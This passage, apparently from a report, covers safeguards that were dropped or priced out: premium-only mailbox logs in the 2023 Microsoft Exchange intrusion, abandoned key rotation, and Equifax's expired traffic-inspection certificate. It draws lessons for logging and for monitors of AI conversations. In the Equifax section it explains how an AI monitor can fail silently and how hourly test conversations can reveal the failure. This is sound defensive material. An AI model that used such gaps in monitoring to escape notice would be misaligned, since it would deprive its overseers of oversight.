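A hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

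The State Department found the intrusion through MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. At the time, Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium auditing service, which the department's G5 licence included. The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that looked for unusual access. The activity it flagged on June 16 could have been normal, and the alert had been wrong before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

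Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the log. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that the group had taken the department's data two days earlier. Later records showed that the group first gained access on June 6. Microsoft switched on the premium logs for Commerce, but they covered only activity from then on. Microsoft had never collected the earlier records, so Commerce couldn't buy them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims lacked the logs too.

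An AI company that stored only 5 percent of its conversations would be in much the same position after most incidents, because it could start recording more but couldn't recover the conversations it had discarded. At the lower storage price in the example above, discarding them would have saved less than $10 a month. Storing everything carries a risk that isn't included in the storage bill, because conversations can contain medical or financial details that a thief could steal. A company can limit that risk by restricting access and deleting old records on a fixed schedule.

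The case weakly supports the view that charging separately for a safeguard discourages people from using it. The G5 licence covers more than logging, so an organisation may have declined it for other reasons. The 22 victims are also not a fair sample of Microsoft's customers, because spies chose them. Buying the log wasn't enough, because organisations also had to analyse it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few did so in detail and that smaller ones would find this difficult. The State Department drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access for its alerts.

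Microsoft's own records also had gaps. It dated the start of the intrusion to May 15, but the Board heard that the group may have got in earlier, because Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days and any record of earlier access might have been deleted. It also had no logs showing how or when the group stole the key.

The stolen key still worked because Microsoft had abandoned another safeguard. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, so a key from 2016 was still valid in 2023. This documented removal fits the pattern in which a safeguard's visible drawback outweighs its invisible benefit, although the drawback here was an outage rather than a cloud bill or added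 delay.

### Microsoft makes the logs free

In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would give more customers the email-access log at no extra charge. It also promised them more than 30 other types of log data that had been available only to premium customers, and doubled the default retention period for standard logs from 90 to 180 days.

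The intrusion probably hastened a change that was already under discussion. In the same announcement, Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said the agency had been working with Microsoft on the logs for more than a year. The following March, the Board wrote that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop" across the cloud industry.

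CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) reports that Microsoft introduced the free logs between September 2023 and June 2024 for customers with E3 or G3 licences and above. Customers had to switch on two of the logs themselves. Some cheaper business licences offered auditing but left it off by default, so a small company could have had access to free logs without recording anything.

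Even without the charge, customers still had to cover the cost of analyzing the logs, and the Board expected many of them to need more tools to do it. Microsoft also kept longer default retention as a premium feature. Even 180 days of logs may be too few to investigate a patient attacker. For systems that hold signing keys, the Board recommended that cloud providers keep logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

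### The device that stopped inspecting traffic at Equifax

A company can also pay for a monitor that isn't working. The credit bureau Equifax had installed a device to inspect network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic identity document, to read encrypted traffic. The certificate expired and nobody renewed it, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected.

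Attackers took data for about 76 days from May 13, 2017, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. They ran about 9,000 database queries and obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people. On July 29, an administrator making routine checks found the fault and renewed the certificate. Once the device was inspecting traffic again, the administrator recognised signs of the intrusion.

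Official accounts differ on how long an expired certificate had kept the device from inspecting encrypted traffic. According to GAO, Equifax officials said the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, which would be around July 2016. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* says Equifax failed to renew it for 19 months, which would put the expiry around the end of 2015, counting back from the renewal.

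The two figures cover partly different periods. GAO's 10 months end when the breach began, while the 19 months appear to end when Equifax renewed the certificate. Adding the two and a half months of the breach to GAO's figure gives about 12 and a half months. That is still six and a half months short of 19, so the two accounts must use different expiry dates for the certificate. On either account, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic for about a year or more, including the whole of the breach.

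Equifax's expired certificates are the clearest case of a safeguard that lapsed because nobody was checking that it worked. The House Oversight Committee found that the company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, which suggests poor record-keeping across the company. The lapse doesn't look like an attempt to save money, because renewing a certificate costs very little compared with buying and running an inspection device.

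The device failed open, so customers noticed nothing. If it had failed closed, the website would have stopped working and someone would probably have renewed the certificate that day. The lack of alerts didn't reveal the failure either, because a monitor that inspects nothing raises as few alerts as one on a quiet network. An AI team that sees its monitor's alerts fall to zero could also wrongly assume that there is nothing to catch, especially if its monitoring bill falls too.

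Equifax's ordinary logs survived, and investigators used them to work out which data the attackers had taken. The company had lost the ability to detect the attack as it happened but could still reconstruct it afterward, which Commerce could not fully do.

A team can guard against this kind of lapse by regularly sending its monitor a harmful test conversation and raising an alarm if the monitor misses it. Running one test an hour, or about 720 a month, would cost about $10 at the judge's price in the earlier example. The tests should bypass any sampling, because if the judge reads only 5 percent of them, there is a 29 percent chance that it will read none on a given day even when everything works. The team would then have to go about three days without a detected test before it could be reasonably sure that something had broken.

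### Legal duties to keep logs

The law can require logs to be kept, whatever a product team would prefer. Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

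High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A shop's AI assistant that answers questions about refunds would generally fall outside these articles, so its owner could still decide how much to record.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set a start date of August 2, 2026, for the high-risk uses it lists and August 2, 2027, for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. A company's start date therefore depends on the amended law and on how the company uses AI.

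These articles affect storage much more than review. A company that stored only a random 5 percent of its records would struggle to show that it had recorded the events relevant to risk. But the logging articles don't require anyone to read every record, so the company could keep them all and have a judge review a sample. Other parts of the Act require providers and users to monitor high-risk systems, but don't set a share of traffic they must review. Where storage is priced by volume, the logging duty is cheap to meet, at least for text. Six months of text from the example assistant would take up 120 gigabytes, which would cost $3.60 a month to store at an illustrative monthly price of three cents per gigabyte.

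A logging requirement may not be enough if meeting it requires an expensive product. A 2021 government memorandum had already set logging requirements for US federal agencies when the intruders read Commerce's email. When CISA announced the free logs for federal agencies, it said they would help more agencies meet those requirements, which implies that some had not been meeting them while Microsoft charged extra.
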